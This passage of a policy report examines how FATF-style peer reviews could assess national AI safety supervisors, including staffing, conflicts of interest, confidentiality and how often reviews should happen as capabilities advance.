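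The FATF has no comparable check, because nobody comes across a known sample of successful money laundering. The assessors in this example could reasonably give a moderate rating if the supervisor had handled the reported cases well, and a low one if it had filed them without acting on them.

### What could carry over

Features of peer review that work for banks or diamonds depend on conditions that may not hold for AI. The table covers six of these conditions as of late 2026.

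| Feature | Condition it needs | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings for law and results (FATF) | An agreed standard, and enough enforcement to judge | Not yet: the EU has detailed law but a short record, and there is no shared standard |
| Consensus to alter a draft (FATF) | Several governments willing to oppose an undeserved upgrade | Possibly: rivals would object to favours for each other, if both took part |
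| Published ratings (FATF) | Findings that make sense without secret details | Mostly: a rating of the supervisor need not describe a model's weaknesses |
| Automatic follow-up (FATF) | Thresholds that members accept in advance, and a cost for failing | No: the states most affected can predict who would fail, and no market reacts |
| Consent to visits (CTED, Kimberley) | A reason for governments to say yes | Partly: states seeking help have one, but leading AI states would lose little by refusing |
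| Civil society on teams (Kimberley) | Independent experts with access to evidence and protection from reprisals | Partly: such experts exist, but secrecy would keep them from some files |

Automatic follow-up would be the most valuable of these and the hardest to get. The FATF's members have accepted general thresholds but rejected one that would have put several large economies at risk of listing. With AI, almost any strict threshold would mainly affect the United States and China from the start.

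An AI list would also need someone to react to it as foreign banks react to the grey list, and chip exporters are the obvious candidates. But the United States already restricts chip exports to China for strategic reasons, and it tightened the limits again on 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trager and colleagues concede that certification would probably be necessary for buying chips but not sufficient. A good rating would then do little to help China buy American chips.

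Separate ratings seem to be the safest feature to copy because they require neither penalties nor cooperation between rival states. A single country could invite a trial review once it had a law to assess.

### Few hosts, and the main ones are rivals

Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, so most countries would have no developer to review. Some of these countries would still matter, because a company could rent a data centre abroad to avoid strict rules at home. A stolen model could also run almost anywhere, since running a model takes far less computing power than training one. The FATF covers small financial centres for a similar reason. Assessors could give most countries a short review of their data centres and reserve full reviews for states that host developers.

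Trager and colleagues suggest that the international body could also monitor companies for governments that can't afford their own technical agency. This would help small states, but the body should not then rate its own monitoring.

Few states host frontier AI developers, which weakens the usual logic of peer review. An FATF assessor's government expects a similar evaluation in turn. Most governments judging the United States on AI would never face the same questions, so they would have less reason to be lenient. But American officials could dismiss them as outsiders who had never supervised a frontier developer. The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten states with the most advanced nuclear technology, and the paper suggests something similar for AI. Reserved seats might keep the leading states involved, but they would also give those states influence over their own reviews, as the permanent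 members of the Security Council have over CTED's reviews.

Rivalry between the major powers is a harder problem. They broadly agree that planes should fly safely and nuclear weapons should not spread, but they are competing for the lead in AI, and each could use a review to learn about its rivals' companies. Bessent said in November that the understanding on military AI would not affect this competition and that American laboratories needed to stay ahead.

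Two separate clubs therefore seem more likely than one worldwide review. Trager and colleagues expect that a club of aligned states would be quicker to set up and more willing to share information, but outsiders would see it as less legitimate. China's new organisation, Waico, could become the basis for another club. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that Waico can influence how countries use AI even without formal authority. Reviews inside each club could still improve supervision, but they would not let the United States and China check on each other.

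The planned incident channel might do a little of that. If one country warned the other about an incident involving a developer based there, it could find out whether the supervisor there already knew. That would test one narrow part of the system without sending inspectors abroad.

### Commercial and security secrets

A supervisor's files may contain commercially valuable training methods, or test results that explain how to get dangerous biological advice from a model. Assessors from a rival government can't expect to read these details, but often they wouldn't need them to judge the supervisor. Records with the technical findings blacked out could still show who ran a test, when the results arrived, what the supervisor decided and how soon the company complied.

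Writing the standard may risk exposing more technical secrets than checking compliance with it. Suppose a company finds a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power. A licensing threshold based on computing power should then fall by a factor of ten, but proposing the change would reveal to competitors that such a method exists. Trager and colleagues discuss letting a state recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason, but admit this would be less persuasive.

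They also point to the IAEA, which began using governments' intelligence after the discovery of secret nuclear sites in Iraq. The agency let only a few staff see the intelligence, made them sign confidentiality agreements and punished breaches. Governments could also brief its director general privately. The authors think such measures would help with AI but would not solve the problem.

Secrecy also conflicts with the FATF's rule that a country must prove its own case. If assessors treat every withheld file as a failure, governments will refuse the review, but if assessors accept every claim of secrecy, governments can use such claims to hide bad supervision. Random sampling might help. Assessors could pick case numbers from a complete register, and people whom both sides had cleared could read those files on the supervisor's premises. The report would state how many files the government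 refused to open. Someone would still have to check that the register was complete.

### What companies already report

Under the closest existing arrangement, companies report on themselves. In October 2023 the G7 agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima Process, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies that choose to take part answer a common set of questions about how they identify risks, secure their systems and deal with incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

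Publication lets researchers compare companies and hold them to what they wrote. However, taking part is voluntary, the OECD does not audit the answers, and nobody rates them. In these respects the framework resembles the early trafficking treaties, which relied on self-reporting alone. The code also comes from the G7, which does not include China.

The framework and a peer review would examine different things, since a company can describe its security team accurately even if its government has no power to inspect that team's work. But assessors could use the published answers to decide what to ask. If a developer wrote that outside experts test its models before release, assessors could ask the supervisor who those experts were, whether it had seen their reports, and what it would have done if the company had ignored them. A supervisor that had taken the company's word would have a poor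 case for a good effectiveness rating, even if the company had told the truth.

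## Who could assess national AI safety regimes?

Reviewing a dozen countries a year would take about 60 to 72 assessors, with teams as large as the FATF's. Governments could probably find that many people, because only some would have to be AI specialists. It would be harder to find specialists who have no ties to the developers and whom the country under review would trust with its files.

### How the FATF gets its assessors

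Each FATF member owes the organisation a minimum contribution of people, calculated with a formula set by the plenary. Assessors, reviewers who check drafts and experts who handle follow-up all count towards it. The FATF's October 2024 procedures require its secretariat to estimate every two years how many people the FATF will need. Members then receive non-binding targets, and the plenary gets an update on their progress at least once a year.

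A member that still has not provided enough people when the round ends in June 2031 must pay a charge based on the value of those it did not provide. The plenary can also suspend a member for serious or continuous failure to meet the basic commitments of membership. The charge should discourage governments from leaving the work to others, but a rich member might prefer to pay, and any member could ignore its targets for years before the charge is due, leaving teams without enough people.

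Assessors must pass a training course, and the FATF considers how well they did when it chooses a team. The courses are short. For example, one that the FATF and MONEYVAL held in Helsinki in January 2024 lasted five days and had 45 participants, according to MONEYVAL's *Annual Report for 2024* (2025). That is long enough to teach the method to somebody who already supervises banks, but it would not be long enough to teach them how to judge a test for dangerous AI capabilities.

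There is some evidence that governments are reluctant to supply people for evaluations. MONEYVAL reports concern that its members participate unevenly, and it has asked them for money and for experienced officials on secondment. It expects its current round to take about seven and a half years, compared with the six the FATF plans for its own.

MONEYVAL has 33 members to evaluate, so it needs roughly 22 to 26 assessors a year. A course in Riga in April 2024 had 39 participants, including some MONEYVAL staff. The shortage of assessors may therefore have less to do with training than with getting ministries to release people. Only 16 of the 33 members sent anyone to train in Riga or Helsinki, though some of the others may already have had trained assessors.

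Shortening the cycle from ten years to six makes this harder because it raises the yearly demand for assessors by two thirds. AML Intelligence, a trade publication, predicted that this would strain the regional bodies' staff and the members that have to lend people. It also pointed out that in countries with little capacity, the officials who write reports for the FATF are often the ones who are supposed to carry out the reforms.

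There is less evidence on the quality of assessors' work. Under the rules of the West African regional body, GIABA (2026), if an assessor's written work is late or below a minimum standard, the secretariat complains to the head of the assessor's national delegation, who should try to get a proper text within two weeks. If that fails, GIABA's director general takes the matter to the chair of its technical commission. These rules suggest that poor work is a known problem, but they don't show how common it is.

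### An estimate for AI

The figures below are illustrative. They assume teams of five or six, as at the FATF, and count placements. A placement is one person serving on one review.

| What the reviews cover | Reviews a year | Placements a year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 jurisdictions, once every six years | 33 | 167 to 200 |
| 12 states with frontier developers, every year | 12 | 60 to 72 |
| The same 12 states, plus a short review of the other 188 by two people every six years | 43 | 123 to 135 |

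Twelve is a generous estimate of the number of states to review, since most frontier developers are in the United States or China. But reviewing even 12 states every year would take almost twice as many assessors as the 32 to 38 a year that the FATF needs for its own 38 members.

The reviews would also need outside reviewers and secretariat staff. The FATF normally has three outside reviewers check each report, and GIABA considers three secretariat staff the best number for most evaluations. At those rates, 12 reviews would add 36 reviewer roles and 36 staff roles, although one person could fill several.

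Each assessor is also committed, part-time, for about 15 months, because the FATF normally confirms a team at least seven months before the visit and holds the plenary debate about eight months after it. With 60 to 72 new placements a year, about 75 to 90 people would be working on reviews at any one time. Each country's next team would have to start before the previous one had finished, unless the AI reviews were much quicker than the FATF's.

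### How many need to understand frontier AI?

Assessing a national AI safety regime would take several kinds of expertise. Suppose a supervisor received worrying test results from a developer but still let the developer release the model. An AI specialist could judge whether the results should have caused alarm, and a lawyer could establish whether the supervisor had the power to delay the release. Someone who had supervised banks or airlines might notice if the supervisor was afraid of the developer, and would know which files to ask for. If the developer had also promised to fix a security weakness, a computer-security expert would have to check whether it had.

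Two AI specialists per team would probably be enough, along with a lawyer, a security expert and one or two experienced supervisors. This would reduce specialist placements to 24 a year, with about 30 specialists working at a time. The other assessors could come from agencies that don't work on AI, which many more countries have.

Government AI safety institutes are the most obvious source of the specialists. These bodies study the risks of advanced AI, and some test models themselves. By August 2024 the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada had one, according to the policy brief *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). The brief adds that people often count the EU's AI Office as a similar body. The British institute has since become the AI Security Institute.

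Those six bodies could not share the specialist work equally, because American specialists, for example, could not assess the United States. With an equal split, each would have about five people on review teams at any time. An institute with 100 researchers could manage that, but one with 20 would be lending a quarter of them part-time, leaving fewer people to test models.

A network of AI safety institutes, which governments proposed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, could help by keeping a common list of assessors and training them together. But the governments that signed the Seoul Declaration are mostly rich and broadly aligned with one another, and China is not among them. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groups of countries that might write safety standards. It rates the Seoul signatories high on expertise but low on legitimacy,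 and a group open to all countries low on expertise but high on legitimacy. According to the paper, adding China to the Seoul group would keep expertise high and raise legitimacy to medium, but make the group somewhat slower.

Choosing assessors involves much the same trade-off as writing standards, which is the brief's subject. A team drawn entirely from the Seoul signatories might be technically excellent, but China would still have an easy reason to dismiss its report. Including a bank supervisor from Brazil or an aviation lawyer from Kenya would make the report harder to dismiss and add skills the team needs anyway.

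Universities and independent testing organisations could supply more specialists. Academics may be freer to criticise, but many have never worked inside a regulator or handled confidential files. Independent testers know more about how developers run evaluations, partly because they work with those developers.

### Ties to the developers

Only a few companies build frontier models, so many of the people who understand the models best have worked for one of these companies, want to work for one or need its permission to do their research. A review team would assess the national supervisor rather than the company, so the conflict of interest would be less direct. It would still matter, because a critical report could lead to stricter supervision of the company.

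A former employee who still owns shares could lose money if that happened, and an employee of a competing developer might gain. An independent tester who had examined the model for the company could be judging their own work. A tester who relied on early access to the company's next model would have a reason to be lenient, even if nobody at the company ever mentioned that access.

The FATF relies on its assessors to disclose such conflicts. Disclosure works reasonably well for shares or a past job, which somebody can check. It works badly when an official would like to join a developer next year, because the official has nothing definite to declare. The developer may also pay far more than any government does.

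Stricter rules could prevent some of these conflicts of interest. The reviewing body could require assessors to sell their shares in developers, stay off reviews of any country where they had recently worked for a developer, and agree not to take a job with a developer in the reviewed country for a year after the report. Each rule would also exclude some good candidates. With only about 24 specialist placements to fill a year, the body could probably still be strict about shares and recent employers. Young researchers would object most to the ban on future jobs, and they might want to be paid for accepting it.

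Former employees may know better than anyone where a company hides its problems, so a review should use what they know. The review team could interview them as witnesses, as FATF teams interview banks, without giving them a say in the ratings.

Independent testers are a harder case because they may need continued access to do any useful work. The best protection would be a legal right of access that the developer could not withdraw. Until testers have that right, a tester who depends on one developer's goodwill should not assess the agency that supervises that developer.

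### Officials from rival states

An assessor lent by a government also remains that government's employee. This is tolerable for most subjects. A French official who learns how Malaysia investigates money laundering learns little that could hurt Malaysia. But an American official reading a Chinese supervisor's files on a new AI model, or a Chinese official reading American ones, might learn commercially or militarily valuable information.

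The FATF's confidentiality rules forbid participants to pass on documents, but the FATF lets the experts who monitor countries with serious deficiencies advise their own governments on a country's progress, as long as this does not interfere with their independence. The rules were not written for AI assessments, where the assessed state might fear exactly this kind of briefing.

The penalties for a leak are weak as well. If GIABA has serious grounds to believe that someone broke confidentiality, it can inform that person's minister and ask for suitable measures, such as removal from the evaluation. This might deter an official from talking carelessly, but it would not deter one whose minister had asked for the information.

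A state could demand a veto over its assessors to protect itself, but it might use the veto to remove anyone known to be tough. A fairer rule might allow it two objections per review, with written reasons, and let the reviewing body pick the replacements. Rivals could take part without seeing the files. A Chinese official could comment on the draft report on the United States and question its authors in the plenary, as FATF members do with one another's reports. People from countries that both sides accepted could do the on-site work. It is doubtful that Washington and Beijing could agree on such countries, but Singapore, which has its own AI safety institute, might be a candidate.

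### Lent officials, permanent staff or private experts

The reviewing body could borrow assessors from governments, as the FATF does; employ its own, as CTED does; or accredit private experts and hire them for each review.

| | Cost to the reviewing body | Independence | Access to sensitive files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials lent by states | Low, since governments supply the people | They answer to a government with its own interests | Good among allies, poor among rivals |
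| Permanent international staff | High and regular | No national employer, but they depend on states for money and consent | Potentially the best, after vetting |
| Accredited private experts | Varies with the number of reviews | Weak if they also work for developers or governments | Uncertain, and states may refuse to clear them |

Borrowing assessors saves the reviewing body money, but an institute that lends a good researcher still bears the cost of their time for part of 15 months. In return, its researcher learns how another country supervises developers, which could be valuable while every country is still working out how to do it. GIABA tells its assessors to avoid narrow comparisons with their own country's practices, advice that would be especially useful in a field with so little shared practice.

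A permanent staff of 20 to 24 assessors, about the size of CTED's expert staff, could cover the 12 countries if each person could serve on three reviews a year. An AI body would need more than the $8 million CTED had in 2012, because prices have risen and AI specialists are expensive, but several governments together could easily afford it. Keeping the staff's knowledge current would be harder. Someone who left a laboratory three years ago may not know how developers now test their models, so the body would need short contracts or regular exchanges with the institutes.

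Private experts could fill that gap, since many of them still do technical work, but they might treat governments as customers. A consultancy of the kind that MONEYVAL now keeps away from its assessors could sell one country advice on passing an AI review and then assess another. Accreditation should therefore bar experts from advising any government due for review. The reviewing body should also choose and pay the experts itself, because a firm hired by the country under review would have an obvious incentive to be lenient.

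A mixed team looks better than any of these options alone. One permanent employee could lead each review and keep the method consistent. Governments could lend two or three people with experience in law, security and supervision, and the two AI specialists could come from an institute in a third country or from the accredited list. Twelve such teams would fill the 60 to 72 placements. Only 12 of those would be for permanent staff, so four employees could cover them by leading three reviews each.

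The FATF's contribution rule could help pay for this if states chose at the start of each cycle whether to provide people or money, instead of being charged at the end. A country with no AI specialists could then pay for somebody else's, and the reviewing body would know early how many it could hire.

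## Can reviews held years apart keep up with AI?

Even with enough assessors, a review on the FATF's timetable would often describe AI models that developers had already replaced. The FATF plans to evaluate each country every six years and checks its progress after three. Kimberley Process visits can be up to five years apart, as Benson notes. These gaps matter less if reviewers examine laws and supervisors, which change more slowly than models. But the FATF's experience with virtual assets, such as cryptocurrencies, shows that slow supervisors are part of the problem.

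### Two speeds

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times people on each task, then works out the task length at which a model's success rate falls to a set level, usually 50% or 80%. In METR's original chart, this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

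The table applies that rate to the intervals in the reviews. The last column uses a much slower rate for comparison.

| Interval | Length | Growth if task length doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF visit to plenary, minimum | 29 weeks | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| Cut-off date for the FATF standards to plenary | 15 months | 13 times | 2.4 times |
| FATF report to follow-up | 3 years | 512 times | 8 times |
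| Longest gap between Kimberley visits | 5 years | about 33,000 times | 32 times |
| FATF cycle | 6 years | about 262,000 times | 64 times |

The 29 weeks and the cut-off date both come from the FATF's October 2024 procedures. The cut-off date determines which version of the standards assessors apply. For a report due at the October 2026 plenary, it was 1 July 2025.

These figures are arithmetic, not a forecast. Eighteen doublings would take a model from 16-hour tasks to ones that would take a person about 2,100 working years, and nobody could time people on those. Even current models are hard to measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR has since added longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026)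 still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

The trend seems more reliable than any single measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the estimated length of task a model can complete too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time, and the public data can't be used to test this.

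A more basic objection is that the test tasks are unlike most work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong. He points to internal OpenAI data in which the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. METR's own update partly supports him. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

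Reviewers don't need to settle this dispute. Even if the length of tasks models can complete doubled only once a year, models would change so much in six years that an old finding about whether a supervisor could test them would be of little use.

### What changes slowly

But assessors would be reviewing governments, whose laws, budgets and agencies change more slowly than AI does. If a review finds that a supervisor has no power to inspect a developer's security, that finding stays true until the law changes, however many models the developer releases.

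Virtual assets are a good test of this argument because the FATF had to extend an old standard to a new and fast-changing technology. It brought virtual assets under Recommendation 15 in October 2018 and adopted the detailed requirements in June 2019. The FATF (2026) gives the ratings that countries have since received in evaluations and follow-up reports.

| FATF update | Jurisdictions assessed | Compliant or largely compliant | Share |
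|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 53 | 12 | 23% |
| 2023 | 98 | 25 | 26% |
| 2024 | 130 | 33 | 25% |
| 2025 | 138 | 41 | 30% |
| 2026 | 149 | 52 | 35% |

By April 2026, seven and a half years after the change, only one of the 205 jurisdictions in the global network was fully compliant with the new requirements. Of the rest, 51 were largely compliant, 64 were partially compliant, 33 were non-compliant and 56 had no rating on them.

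Governments change slowly, so a full evaluation of every country each year would probably have found many of the same gaps each time. But criminals changed their methods faster. The FATF describes a Cambodian financial group that laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025. After the issuer of a stablecoin (a virtual asset tied to the value of a currency) froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the group, the group launched its own stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze.

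Supervisors have also fallen behind newer parts of the market. In decentralised finance, software carries out trades and loans without a conventional intermediary. The FATF's rules cover these arrangements if somebody controls them. Of the 142 jurisdictions that answered the FATF's questions about them in 2026, 132 had not identified any such arrangement on their territory, and only two had licensed or registered one.

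Some governments have responded by wholly or partly banning virtual-asset firms, which is quicker to write into law than a system of supervision. The share of respondents with such a ban rose from 11% in 2023 to 23% in 2026. Yet only six of the 33 jurisdictions with a ban were rated largely compliant, and none was rated higher, because a government still has to assess the risks and find the people who ignore the ban. A country with no AI developers might likewise prohibit the training of very large models but be unable to detect a foreign company doing so in a rented data centre.

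With AI, a good rating could also go out of date without any change in the law. Suppose a supervisor has ten specialists who can test this year's models properly. Next year's models might need tests that run for weeks and skills that none of the ten have. The supervisor would have the same powers and staff but do its job worse. Ratings for effectiveness would therefore go out of date faster than ratings for technical compliance, so it would make sense for a review body to check them more often.

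### Acting between reviews

The FATF's October 2024 procedures already give it three ways to act before a country's next evaluation.

The FATF's follow-up check against revised standards covers even countries with a good rating under the old text, so those evaluated early in a cycle can't avoid new duties for six years. But when a standard is revised just after the cut-off date, it can take 15 months to reach the plenary and three more years to reach the follow-up. The follow-up also covers only the law, and how well the country applies the new rule normally isn't assessed until the next full evaluation.

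The plenary can also respond when a country's performance gets worse, for example because a court weakens the police's powers or parliament repeals a law. If compliance with one of the six core Recommendations has fallen far enough, the plenary may require a report and a new rating. For the other Recommendations, it can only ask the country to fix the problem during follow-up. If effectiveness has dropped, it may require a report on the outcome concerned and then decide whether an expert should look more closely.

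Under these rules, the plenary could not have demanded a new rating in response to the American exemption from company-ownership reporting, because company ownership is not a core Recommendation. The Treasury announced the exemption in March 2025, and the FATF's lower rating came out about 20 months later. It came that soon only because a full evaluation was already due. An AI review body would need to treat the loss of a supervisor's main powers as a core matter, since a government could remove them in a day.

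Nomination for ICRG review is the fastest route. Any delegation can nominate a country that has seriously weakened its laws since its last evaluation, if the nomination is made in writing at least a month before the group's next meeting. There are three rounds of meetings a year, so the plenary could decide within a few months. But the nominating government has to accuse another openly, and a small country that depends on American or Chinese technology would be unlikely to nominate the United States or China.

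The Kimberley Process's annual reports and review missions can also be slow. Governments may not read about a January event until the annual report arrives almost 15 months later. The mission to Zimbabwe arrived eight months after the army's killings at Marange.

### Quarterly reports from supervisors

An AI review body could ask each national supervisor for a short report every three months. The report might cover the incidents companies had reported, the models the supervisor had tested, any releases it had delayed, and the number of technical staff. The review body could then notice a developing problem years before the next visit.

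The FATF's surveys on virtual assets show that governments' own reports are weak evidence of compliance. In 2026, 86% of the governments that answered said they had assessed the risks of virtual assets. But in the FATF's evaluations and follow-ups, only 48 of 149 jurisdictions (32%) met or mostly met the criterion on assessing those risks and acting on them. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the criterion covers more than the survey question and some of the ratings are old. Still, some answers were plainly confused, since some governments reported inspecting virtual-asset firms but also said they had never licensed or registered one.

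Quarterly reports could also be unfair. In the FATF's survey, 58 jurisdictions did not reply, and the FATF assumed that they had made no progress. But a government with only two officials to do the work may have made progress and not had time to reply. A supervisor that reports 40 incidents may look worse than one that reports none because it never asks about them. The review body should use the reports to decide what to ask about, check a few of them at random, and leave ratings to people who have seen the files.

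### Reviews after an incident

A serious incident, such as the theft of an AI model, could automatically trigger a visit to the country by a small team within a month. If the rules defined such incidents in advance, no government would have to propose the visit, and the country's allies could not block it.

A team sent to investigate a theft would learn a lot about security but might miss a worse weakness in how the supervisor tests models. It would also know the outcome, which makes a reasonable decision look careless. Incidents depend partly on luck, so one can happen under a competent supervisor, and years can pass without one under a negligent supervisor.

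The greatest unfairness would be to open countries, which would receive more review teams than secretive ones because more incidents become public where journalists and company staff can speak freely. This would give companies and governments another reason to keep incidents quiet. The rules could weaken that incentive by requiring only a brief check when the company reported the incident promptly, and a longer review when outsiders discovered it.

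### Reviews when models reach a threshold

A review could begin when a developer's model reaches an agreed level of capability, rather than after an incident has caused harm. Assessors would then check whether the national supervisor can test models of that kind.

The timing of a review would then depend on the measurement. If a model's measured task length is off by a factor of 2.3, or about 1.2 doublings, the review could start nearly five months too early or too late, assuming a doubling every four months. Somebody also has to test each model in time. METR says its capacity is limited, so its results may come some time after a release, and it may skip some models.

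A recent case at Anthropic shows how a threshold can lead to argument. The company had set its threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point, and it invited METR to examine the claim. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. On these numbers, a company and a rival could disagree about whether the company had crossed the threshold.

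A threshold would also put the greatest burden on developers that test their models thoroughly and publish the results. Others could avoid a review of their supervisor by putting off the tests. A fixed maximum interval between reviews, perhaps a year for countries with frontier developers, would limit what developers gain by delaying.

### Short reviews of one subject

Assessors could also examine a single subject, such as incident reporting, in all the countries with frontier developers at the same time. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic on one difficult question. That was a review of a company rather than a government, but 11 weeks is shorter than the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete, even at the fast rate.

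The review also differed from an FATF evaluation in how much was made public. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's 80% estimate from the public report, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR conceded that readers must rely on its judgement more than they ideally would. A government could demand similar cuts, and a team with only a few weeks would have little time to contest them.

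A review of one subject can also miss how the parts of a system affect each other. A supervisor might handle every reported incident well because the law defines "incident" so narrowly that few companies have to report anything. And whoever chooses the subject can favour a country by picking something it does well, so the review body should set the list of subjects several years ahead.

However, reviewing all countries within the same few months would be fairer in one respect than evaluating them one after another, as the FATF does. In a six-year cycle, a country reviewed at the start would be judged on how it supervised very different AI models from those a rival reviewed at the end had to supervise. Simultaneous reviews would remove most of that difference.

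### Where to save time

The 29 weeks between an FATF visit and the plenary are hard to shorten without making mistakes more likely and giving the country less chance to correct them. The country has four weeks to comment on the first draft and three on the second, and the outside reviewers and other governments need time too.

It would be safer to act on urgent findings before the report is finished. FATF assessors already give the government a written summary of their preliminary findings at the end of a visit. An AI review body could do the same and require the government to respond to the urgent findings within a month, while the ratings followed at the normal pace. Some preliminary findings will be wrong, so they should stay confidential and carry no penalty.

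Full reviews would still be necessary, but they could be less frequent. Reviewing 12 countries every three years instead of every year would require 20 to 24 places on full review teams each year, down from 60 to 72. The 40 to 48 places saved would be enough for 13 to 16 three-person short reviews a year, so every country could still expect an annual visit.
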